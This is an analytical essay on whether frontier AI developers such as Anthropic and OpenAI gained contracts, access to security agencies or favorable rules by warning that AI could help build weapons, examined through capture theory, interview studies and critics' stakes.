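# Did AI companies gain from warning that AI is a weapons risk? Regulatory capture and the national-security framing of frontier AI

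## The accusation and the concepts behind it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as well as Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Since 2023, some of these companies have warned governments that AI models could help people build biological and other weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the US Senate this warning in 2023. Critics say the warnings were good for business. They usually accuse the companies of regulatory capture, which means regulation that serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, rather than the public.

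The strongest version of the accusation is as follows. A handful of companies had spent enormous sums on a product that cheaper competitors might soon match. They told officials that the product was too dangerous for general circulation. Officials responsible for weapons threats took the warning seriously and turned to the companies for advice, since they knew the technology best. The companies then became suppliers to the government and used their new standing to argue for rules that their rivals would struggle to meet. The accusation doesn't require anyone to have lied, because a chief executive who sincerely fears a man-made plague can still end up with a protected market.

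The story contains four claims:

1. The warnings gave the companies access to security agencies.
2. The warnings helped them to win defense contracts.
3. The warnings supplied an argument against open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. (A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and customers pay to use it.)
4. The warnings justified rules whose costs fall hardest on smaller rivals.

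Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and each combines a fact about a gain with a guess about its cause. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) lists a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War and says that Claude, Anthropic's model, runs on classified networks through partners such as the software company Palantir. The gain is real, but the department may have wanted a capable model and cared little about what Anthropic had said about pathogens. The best-known critics have argued the claim about contracts least and talk mostly about rules and competitors.

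They also focus mostly on other warnings. In 2023 they targeted the fear that AI might exterminate humanity, and later they also targeted forecasts of mass unemployment. Evidence that a company exaggerated one of these dangers does not show that it exaggerated the risk of biological weapons, or that it profited from warning about that risk.

### Capture, Baptists and bootleggers

The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of capture theory in 1971. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. He listed the favors that a state can grant: direct payments, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that affect substitute products, and fixed prices. The accusation against the AI companies fits this list fairly well. Rules that burden small developers control entry, limits on open-weight models hold back a substitute, and a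 defense contract is a payment, though the government gets something in return. Access to agencies is better seen as a way of getting favors than as a favor itself.

Ernesto Dal Bó, who reviewed the research in 2006, distinguished a broad and a narrow use of the term. The broad use covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does, while the narrow use covers only the process by which regulated monopolies manipulate the agency that should control them. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives a narrow example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines and approved no new trunk carriers in 40 years. Frontier AI has had no comparable federal regulator to capture. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that companies submit voluntarily, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*,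 an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Most of the charges against the AI companies are therefore of capture in the broad sense, and concern their influence on rules not yet written.

A second idea from economics explains how such influence might succeed. Bruce Yandle proposed in 1983 that regulation is most likely to last when two groups want it for different reasons. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supplied the public argument for the ban by supporting it on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported it because it shut down their legal competition for a day. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applied the theory to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI systems. Yandle allowed that Altman's appeal might be altruistic ("who can know?") but argued that a company that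 helps write the standards for everybody else gets a first mover's advantage.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had already put the theory to harsher use. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved vendors, protected from startups and open source. He claimed that the bootleggers win even where the Baptists are right. His evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail"; the same banks, he wrote, are now much larger. The banks' growth after the law does not show that the law caused it, and much of the argument about AI has the same problem.

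During Prohibition, the Baptists and the bootleggers were different people, but an AI company can be both at once, with founders who believe the warning and shareholders who profit from it. Andreessen partly recognized this when he wrote that some Baptists are also bootleggers, though he meant researchers and campaigners who are paid to warn about AI. A company can therefore sincerely believe the warning and also gain from it, so proof of one does not disprove the other.

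Meat inspection is a useful historical case because the public's interest and the big firms' interest partly overlapped. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* is popularly credited with shocking Congress into regulating the Chicago meatpackers in 1906. Malone News, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, draws on the economist Patrick Newman for a less heroic account. European governments had restricted American meat over sanitary concerns, and Congress responded by setting up federal inspection in 1891. Armour, Swift and the other large packers supported it because inspected meat could get back into European markets. By 1906 the dispute was largely about who should pay for the inspectors. Senator Albert Beveridge wanted the packers to pay, but they succeeded in keeping the cost with the Treasury. On Newman's account, they also extended federal compliance requirements to their smaller competitors.

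Malone News treats the big meatpackers' support for federal inspection as a plain case of capture, and the law's effect on smaller competitors supports that reading. But the packers wanted inspection because foreign buyers would trust it, so a sham would have been of little use to them. The same law gave consumers inspected meat, gave large firms an export market, and extended a burden to small ones. Armour and Swift's support for the law helps show who gained from it, but is very little evidence of whether the meat needed inspecting.

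### Threats and races

Economists' theories of capture do little to explain why an appeal to security should work so well. Political scientists use the concept of securitization, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. In their theory, an issue becomes a security issue when somebody presents it as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures, and the relevant audience accepts this. If the audience does not accept it, there has only been an attempt at securitization. The theory does not address whether the threat is real, so saying that someone has securitized AI is not in itself an accusation.

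In 2023 Altman and other executives signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was an attempt in this sense, and its audience has been divided ever since. In September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China.

Trump's answer also appealed to security, but in a different way. Weapons framing presents AI chiefly as a possible aid to biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack, while race framing presents it chiefly as a contest with China that the United States must win. The two tend to lead to different policies. It makes sense to test a model before release, and perhaps to keep its parameters private, if the danger is that it will help a terrorist. But if the danger is that China will get ahead, testing looks like delay, and the government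 should buy American models and otherwise leave developers alone.

Companies use both framings, sometimes together. Wilcox (2026), in an opinion column for The Blaze, quotes Amodei comparing the export of advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." In his October 2025 statement, Amodei says that Anthropic supports the administration's efforts to expand energy supply to win the AI race, and that it refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. Critics invoke the race too, and most of them say that regulation would let China win. This makes it harder to determine which argument led to a given benefit. If a company won a contract or an export rule by talking about China, it did not gain that benefit by warning about biological weapons, even if the same executive made both arguments.

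### The critics and their interests

The free-market critics came first, and many of them invest in startups. A month after his essay, Andreessen said on a podcast that big companies want "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody can do business without large teams of lawyers and policy staff. When Fortune (2023) covered the remark, a spokesperson for his firm, a16z, declined to say which companies he meant. The firm profits when young companies grow large, and rules that favor incumbents, the firms already established in a market, reduce the value of its investments.

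Andrew Ng made a similar charge in October 2023, and he was harder to dismiss as an investor talking up his portfolio. Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's AI research group, and once taught Altman at Stanford. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports his view that some large technology companies spread fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. In TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI To Scare Up*, he added that lobbyists had used that fear to argue for laws that would damage open source. He objected to licensing in particular but did not oppose all regulation. Ng also co-founded Coursera and DeepLearning.AI, whose courses include how to build AI, so he presumably benefits when many people are free to build it.

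Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. His reply is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the fear, but a weaker one to Ng's point about lobbyists, who can use a fear that other people hold honestly.

The accusation took on its national-security form in 2024. On April 29 the Department of Homeland Security announced a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. In an op-ed first published in The Wall Street Journal, a16z complained that no member represented a startup, and that Big Tech had been promoting a message against open source to defense and security agencies. a16z compared this campaign to the way Microsoft, when it dominated the market, often questioned the security of Linux, the free operating system. The op-ed shows who sat on the board, but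 it gives no evidence of what those members told the agencies in private, or that their warnings had earned them their seats. A board on critical infrastructure might have included the largest suppliers anyway.

To its credit, a16z discloses in the op-ed that it had invested billions of dollars in companies that sell directly to the Pentagon and had met thousands of startups that build on open models. So it objected to which technology companies were getting close to the military, and to what they were saying about open source, rather than to military ties in general. In a later essay, a16z again used the language of Baptists and bootleggers and described the political program it had built to defend startups against established firms.

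David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, gave the accusation its best-known wording in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that he also held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. On a podcast that May, he had cited Anthropic's warnings about biological weapons as one example of a legitimate concern exaggerated for headlines, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account. Libertarians made a similar accusation in June, when Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* criticized Amodei for opposing a ten-year ban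 on state AI laws. Sacks had an interest in the dispute both as an investor and as an official defending an administration that wanted little regulation against a company that wanted more.

Joe Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, runs the venture firm 8VC, has backed the weapons maker Anduril, and owns a small stake in Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* reports that he told a Reuters event on September 25, 2026 that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and could end in an oligopoly that controls policy. He objected in particular to money that, he said, people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI had given to outside groups that want stronger regulation. He added that he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic. His complaint carries a little more weight than the same complaint from a rival because he would own part of the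 oligopoly he warns about, but his defense companies have their own reasons to want AI lightly regulated.

That same month the Associated Press asked analysts about the companies' motives, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, said that the leading developers were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. He thought they were presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors ahead of their stock-market listings. Rolfes has no obvious stake in either side, but he was inferring motives from incentives and produced no document in which a company states the plan. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI, made a claim that is easier to check. He said the companies were not asking for more oversight by that agency and were instead promising to set their own auditing terms and pick their own evaluators.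 Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluation lab, so he has a professional interest in the outcome.

By December the accusation had shifted to the evaluators. Amodei had proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organizations that the agencies license. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan blog post, objected that the outside organizations would come from a circle tied to Anthropic by funding, friendship and marriage. This is an accusation of capture in Dal Bó's narrow sense, although the licensed evaluators do not exist yet.

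Large companies have joined the critics too. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and a16z signed a public letter supporting open-weight models. All four probably expect open models to increase demand for what they sell or own, as Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) pointed out. Nvidia's case is the simplest, since it makes the chips that both open and closed models run on. Microsoft's is the oddest, because two years earlier a16z had named it among the companies using safety to suppress open source. Anthropic did not sign. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* took the refusal as proof that the company wanted control, and suggested that it wanted to stop distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, to protect its lead.

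Critics on the left share the suspicion but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now a fellow at the Berkeley Risk & Security Lab, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that exist today. She said AI systems in military technology "are already used to kill people." The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, belongs to the same camp. a16z objects that the weapons warnings might lead to too much regulation of AI, while Shoker objects that they draw attention away from armies, surveillance and data centers, where she thinks there is too little regulation. She sees a defense contract as an embarrassment, while a16z sees it as good business. As a researcher who wants her subject taken seriously, she also has a stake in the debate, but it is small compared with a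 venture fund's.

Some people between these camps want regulation but do not want the companies to write it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that no rules are needed, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Max von Thun, European director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held", but he still saw a conflict of interest because the companies are vulnerable to cheaper models. Some of the people most alarmed about AI have also turned on Anthropic. In November 2026, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and others signed a statement about the company. According to *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, published by the hostile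 newsletter Dossier, the statement accuses Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. The signatories think the danger is real and are unlikely to want an unregulated market.

### The companies' short answer

The companies answer first that they have been giving these warnings for a long time. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to a recent pause in the training of its most advanced models. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called Sacks's attack "perplexing" because the company and the administration agreed in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

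Their more substantial answer is that the rules they support spare small firms. Altman told lawmakers in May 2023 that he did not want to slow down startups or open source, though Fortune (2023) reports that he added they would still need "to comply with things." Anthropic backed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei says that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption, and that harming startups would make no sense when tens of thousands of them are its customers. He told KQED that he did not want "to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition." In August 2026, after Sacks had repeated the charge, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn,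 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

An exemption of this kind is evidence against the claim about smaller rivals, at least for that law and for firms below that size, but not against the other three claims. A revenue threshold doesn't affect who advises the security agencies. It also doesn't settle the dispute over open weights, where Amodei says he does not want a ban but does want mandatory safety tests and limits on distillation. As for contracts, Amodei uses the same statement in which he defends the exemption to promote the $200 million agreement as a sign of how well Anthropic works with the government.

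The blogger Scott Alexander offers a more sweeping defense in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He distinguishes three versions of the accusation: that the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, distracting the public from present harms, or seeking regulatory capture. He calls all three clearly false. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the executives were giving the same warnings before they had companies to enrich. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. This is strong evidence that the fear was not made up for commercial purposes. But the survey question was about extinction, not weapons, and a company may still profit from a belief that an executive held before founding it.

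## How a weapons warning could become a commercial advantage

A company does not profit from a weapons warning just by giving it. Several things have to happen in order:

1. The company tells officials that AI models could help somebody build a weapon.
2. Officials accept this as a security matter that calls for action.
3. They depend on the company to tell them how serious the danger is.
4. The government makes a rule, signs a contract or gives the company regular access to officials.
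5. Rivals lose by it.

In a hypothetical case, a company tells an agency that its newest model helped an amateur grow a dangerous virus. The agency has no test of its own for this, so it adopts the company's. Congress then requires everyone who sells a comparable model to run the same test. Rivals now have to build a test that the company already runs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the process of capture "need not be a corrupt one."

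The whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chain would have about a one in three chance. But some of the alleged gains depend on only some of the links. A company can win a defense contract without any new rule, and even if officials have their own information about the threat. When a company warns that a model could help an attacker, it is also telling military customers that the model is powerful.

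### Whether officials accept the warning

The first step from warning to commercial advantage fails if the company tells officials nothing new. Biologists or intelligence officers may already have raised the danger, in which case the company's warning changes little. This step also fails if officials hear the warning but focus on other concerns.

Something like this may have happened in the Senate. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed six hearings on AI oversight that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including one at which Amodei testified. Leach sorted about 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses kept raising and senators took up: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies had to build it so that it carried American rather than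 Chinese values. Weapons are not among the three, although the companies had ample opportunity to raise them. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21.

Leach also found that senators often repeated the companies' claims without the qualifications. At the first hearing, Altman said that AI tools might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses." A weapons warning could lose its caveats in the same way, though Leach's examples concern benefits.

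Officials can also share a fear and still choose not to act on it. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he dismissed a pause in development because he didn't expect one to happen. Leach concludes that neither Blumenthal nor Altman would consider rules to slow the technology. This is slightly unfair to Altman, who had asked for a licensing agency.

Leach's themes do not include weapons, but that is only weak evidence that senators ignored the subject. Leach looked mainly for familiar stories about technological progress and illustrated the themes with selected passages instead of counting how often each subject came up.

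In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which terms tended to occur within about 15 words of each other in official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They start from the view that all three governments have securitized AI, and ask what each then set out to govern. In the American texts, "risk" had the most connections to other terms, "safety" was closest to "robustness" and "reliability", and the most influential terms were areas of civilian life such as education, employment and finance. No weapons term ranked in the American top five on any of the measures. The European texts centered on "high risk" and on procedures for certifying products. In the Chinese texts, the term closest to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability".

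Governments that share an alarm can respond to it quite differently, and a company that profits from one response may lose from another. A certification system favors companies that can produce the paperwork, while a military program favors those that can get security clearances. Guo and Zhang's results suggest that weapons were not the organizing idea of American AI policy. But published documents reveal little about what defense and intelligence officials believe, and a single paragraph on biological weapons in a long executive order may matter more than its length suggests.

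### Why officials depend on the companies

Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI safety has "enormous potential" for regulatory capture, in an article that Longterm Wiki summarizes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites three of his reasons: the technology changes quickly, the companies know more about it than their regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials therefore need advice repeatedly and have few sources for it. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and that the dominant companies who supply it have their own interests in the outcome. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) likewise lists regulators' dependence on industry information among the subtler routes to capture, along with lobbying and campaign finance. These are reasons to expect capture, but they do not show that it has happened.

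Officials probably depend on AI companies unusually heavily when judging weapons risks. They need to know a model's uplift, meaning how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools. Measuring uplift before release requires access to the model, and the company controls that access. The company also needs the government, because it presumably knows less than the security agencies about real weapons programs and so may be unable to tell whether an alarming answer from its model would help anyone. An agency with its own biologists and its own access to models could end this dependence. CAISI, whose tests are voluntary, is a partial example.

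Public comments on federal AI policy don't support one version of the dependence argument, that companies bury regulators in technical material nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. About half of their comments cited the company's own work, but other groups also cited themselves, and only 10 of the 38 organizations responsible for over half of all self-citations were businesses.

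Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. That seems right, but public comments are the channel where a weapons warning matters least. A company that describes unpublished test results to a security official in a private meeting does not have to cite sources. Public comments may not decide the rules, either. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

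### The channels of influence

Private meetings have no public docket to count, so researchers have to ask people who know how policy gets made. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, one of them with a group, held in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers showed the interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

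| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do, in the experts' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials toward some harms and away from others; offer their own safety policies as a model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet officials privately, host dinners and briefings, lobby through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund university research and supply the computing power it needs |
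| Information management | 9 | Withhold details of models and training data; publicize flattering examples |
| Status | 7 | Trade on technical reputation and on the prestige of their executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored content and co-host events with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Fund candidates; offer officials speaking engagements |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delay the work of bodies that set standards |
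| Information overload | 1 | Send agencies more material than they can assess |

The experts also discussed the revolving door, through which staff move between government and industry, but disagreed on whether it mattered yet.

A weapons warning best fits the agenda-setting channel, which can work in two ways. A company can get its own remedy adopted. One think-tank executive worried that voluntary measures such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A company can also draw attention away from other issues. An AI ethics researcher complained that the focus on generating text and images allowed military, police and surveillance uses to be ignored. A warning about pathogens might have either effect, and diverting attention would help a company that sells to the military even if no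 regulation followed.

Information management is harder to apply to the warnings. The experts mostly described companies withholding information, whereas a company that warns about a weapons risk discloses something unwelcome about its own product. It can still choose which results to disclose and when. One interviewee described a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had fought cybercrime. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company. Someone without their expertise would have had trouble telling the two apart, and would have the same trouble with testimony from an AI company's biologists.

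Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and found some through people they knew. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the companies could not give their side. Because the experts had the list of channels in front of them, some may have named channels they would not have thought of themselves. The figures count how many interviews raised a channel, not how much influence it carried. Fifteen experts could agree that companies try to set the agenda and still be wrong about whether they succeed. The researchers warn against concluding that AI policy has already been captured, and most of their interviewees did not think it had.

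### What kind of rule, and who loses

Companies are accused of using fear to obtain strict rules, but most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. When they described companies invoking national security, the companies were usually arguing that the United States must avoid regulation to beat China. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found a similar pattern in the press. They searched 100 news articles, published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and identified 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. Articles about negotiations and summits tend to report what lobbyists say about regulation, so the sample may exaggerate how common the claim is. Still, if companies mostly argue against rules,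 a company that asks for one is departing from the industry's usual strategy.

Only three of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of these doubted it. One said that developers were not yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had not successfully commercialized their products. That view was reasonable in early 2024 but is much weaker now, since by 2025 Amodei was counting tens of thousands of startups among Anthropic's customers. The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, since the expense already keeps small firms out. This argument is persuasive for firms that want to train a frontier model, but much less so for firms that adapt an open-weight model, because they don't pay for the original training.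 A rule that keeps open-weight models off the market could hurt those firms badly.

A former congressional staffer offered the explanation closest to the invented example. The staffer said large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which spares them further investment and forces competitors up to the same level. The rule doesn't give a company this advantage if it exempts the smaller competitors, or if it costs the company that asked for it more than it costs anyone else.

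### Benefit, motive and sincerity

If a frontier developer warns about biological weapons and later wins a contract, its profit is a reason to check its claims, but not evidence that the warning was false or made for money. Smoke alarm manufacturers also profit from warnings about fire, which is a real danger.

The experts suggested that an AI company might ask for regulation because it believes public safety should come first, wants a political advantage over a competitor that is behaving badly, or wants to turn its existing practices into law. A company with any of these motives would say much the same thing to a Senate committee, so we can learn little about its motive from its testimony. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that favor regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Private conduct is therefore better evidence of motive than testimony, and decisions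 that cost a company money are better still.

Capture can happen even when warnings are sincere. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some people in the industry may genuinely support regulation and still have their positions "accidentally or purposely co-opted" by others with more selfish goals. Suppose a company's researchers worry about ten dangers, and its lobbyists spend their time on the three whose remedies would suit the company. Congress would then hear sincere warnings that had been selected for commercial reasons. A former staffer said that firms can likewise support academics who already sincerely agree with them.

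Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve commercial interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of the companies and investors who make them, including a16z. They also cite a study of Boston, where talk of capture helped legitimize deregulating the city's ride-for-hire industry.

Wei and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. If AI models can help people build biological weapons, and a rule makes this less likely at a reasonable cost, then the rule is not capture, even if it enriches the company that proposed it. If the danger is small, the same rule may leave everyone else worse off. Critics who infer capture from profit alone don't address whether the public lost, and neither do defenders who rely on the sincerity of the warning.

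### Four tests for each alleged gain

For every alleged gain, we can ask four questions about the order of events, how different companies were treated and what happened to their rivals. These are easier to check than what an executive privately hoped for when giving a warning, which nobody can observe.

1. Did the gain follow the warning? A company cannot owe a contract to something it said afterwards, so the wrong order rules the claim out. The right order proves little. Anthropic's defense agreement came after Amodei's warning to the Senate, but AI models became far more capable in between, which may be all the explanation the agreement needs.

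2. Did the firms that warned most gain most? If warnings pay, a company that talks constantly about pathogens should do better than a similar company that seldom mentions them. If both received the same contract or a seat on the same board, the warning was probably not the reason. The companies also differ in size, products and political friends, so one comparison will rarely be enough.

3. Would the gain have come without the warning? This is the hardest test, because it asks about something that did not happen. The best evidence would be a document in which an official gives the warning as a reason for the decision. Failing that, it helps to find a similar decision that officials made when nobody had mentioned weapons. A government that buys cloud computing and satellite images from private companies might well have bought AI models too.

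4. Did rivals lose? The answer should name them and say what they lost: a startup that dropped a product, an open-weight developer that kept a model private, a competitor shut out of a contract. Predictions of harm from investors in those rivals are not enough. If every competitor gained about as much, the warning may have helped the AI industry as a whole, but it gave the company that issued it no advantage over the others.

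## Closeness to security agencies and what it bought

Frontier developers gain access to American security agencies by letting officials test models before release, advising the government, and hiring people who used to make technology policy at the White House. This access is easier to document than its value. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its national-security powers to force Anthropic's two newest models off the market, even though Anthropic had been sharing unreleased models with the government for nearly two years.

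### Testing, advice and hiring

Testing before release is the most substantial form of access. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, examine new models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, both governments, several outside organizations and company staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

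The 2024 agreements came a year after Amodei's warning to the Senate, so the warning could have been a cause. But xAI, Google and Microsoft have since joined the same voluntary program, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* These companies have talked about weapons to very different degrees. Warnings may have helped persuade the government to set up a testing institute, but they do not seem to have determined which developers it works with.

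Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, is more closely tied to the warnings. Since 2024 the two have tested whether Claude can give dangerous help with nuclear weapons. The agency would have little reason to test a chatbot if nobody thought it might help someone build a nuclear weapon. The work has an obvious public purpose, since Anthropic lacks the classified knowledge to do it alone, but it also gives the company a credential few startups could get.

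Seats on advisory boards are probably less valuable. The Homeland Security board of April 2024 included Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and a16z complained that even the smallest organization on it was worth about $1 billion. a16z also pointed out that the AI companies on the board had all publicly called for stronger rules. Altman, for example, had proposed monitoring the most powerful systems in the style of United Nations weapons inspectors. But the companies could have been given seats because of their size rather than their support for stronger rules.

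The companies have also hired former officials. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology on President Biden's National Security Council; Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute; and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. OpenAI gave a board seat to Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency. Such people know how agencies reach decisions and whom to call. But Anthropic's three former Biden officials did not protect it from the Trump administration in 2026. Their knowledge can lose its value after an election, and people who served one president may be unwelcome to the next.

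### What an insider learns

A company that works with the agencies learns early what worries them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company spent ten weeks in discussions with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies while the government developed its executive order of June 2, 2026 on AI security. The order asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic could prepare for the order and perhaps influence it, while a startup would have had to wait for the published text.

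A company close to security agencies may also benefit from what the government knows about weapons. In its own proposal for federal legislation, also from June 2026, OpenAI listed classified intelligence, expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defense, and secure computers among the things only the government can offer. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, agrees that these are real assets but notes that agencies lack usable arrangements for clearances and data sharing. Such a company may therefore learn less from the agencies than outsiders imagine.

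The most concrete benefit is legal permission. American export law covers unpublished technical information about dangerous pathogens, and showing it to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain that this affects safety tests, because evaluators check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it for the sort of information the law controls. Many of the best evaluators are foreign. If a test produces details of how to weaponize anthrax, an American may need a license to show them to a British colleague in San Francisco. Getting a license can take a month or more, and developers try to finish their tests in weeks.

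A developer can apply for an authorization that lasts several years, restrict the work to Americans, or risk breaking the law. Good lawyers and a working relationship with the licensing agencies presumably make it easier to get the authorization. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to remove this obstacle by giving AI companies general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That would also have helped OpenAI's rivals, so the request is poor evidence of a plan to exclude them. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a narrower exception for "approved organizations" that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. These conditions are sensible for people who handle instructions for making anthrax, but approval would also be financially valuable.

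Access can also give a company influence over the tests. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop some of its methods with the developers whose models it will measure. Khan objects that the government could acquire the expertise and do the work alone, and that a government-run system might be faster and more independent, since it would have only about five frontier developers to assess. OpenAI also wants CAISI to be able to revise its standards as the technology changes. Khan warns that such an institution is always open to influence from whoever appears before it with the most technical skill. That influence would be capture in the narrow sense, but so far the arrangement is only a proposal, and it would not let the evaluator block a release.

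### Models for selected customers

In April 2026 Anthropic also began deciding which companies and agencies could use its best model. It announced that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the company would not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Mythos to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything as powerful. The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

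A month later, on May 7, OpenAI did something similar when it began offering a small group of vetted teams GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model with looser restrictions on security work. Machine Herald (2026) notes that Altman had dismissed Anthropic's restricted release days earlier. OpenAI's trusted-access program now has three levels, according to Claw Times. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards, verified defenders get more help with tasks such as analyzing malware, and the top level allows controlled tests of working attacks.

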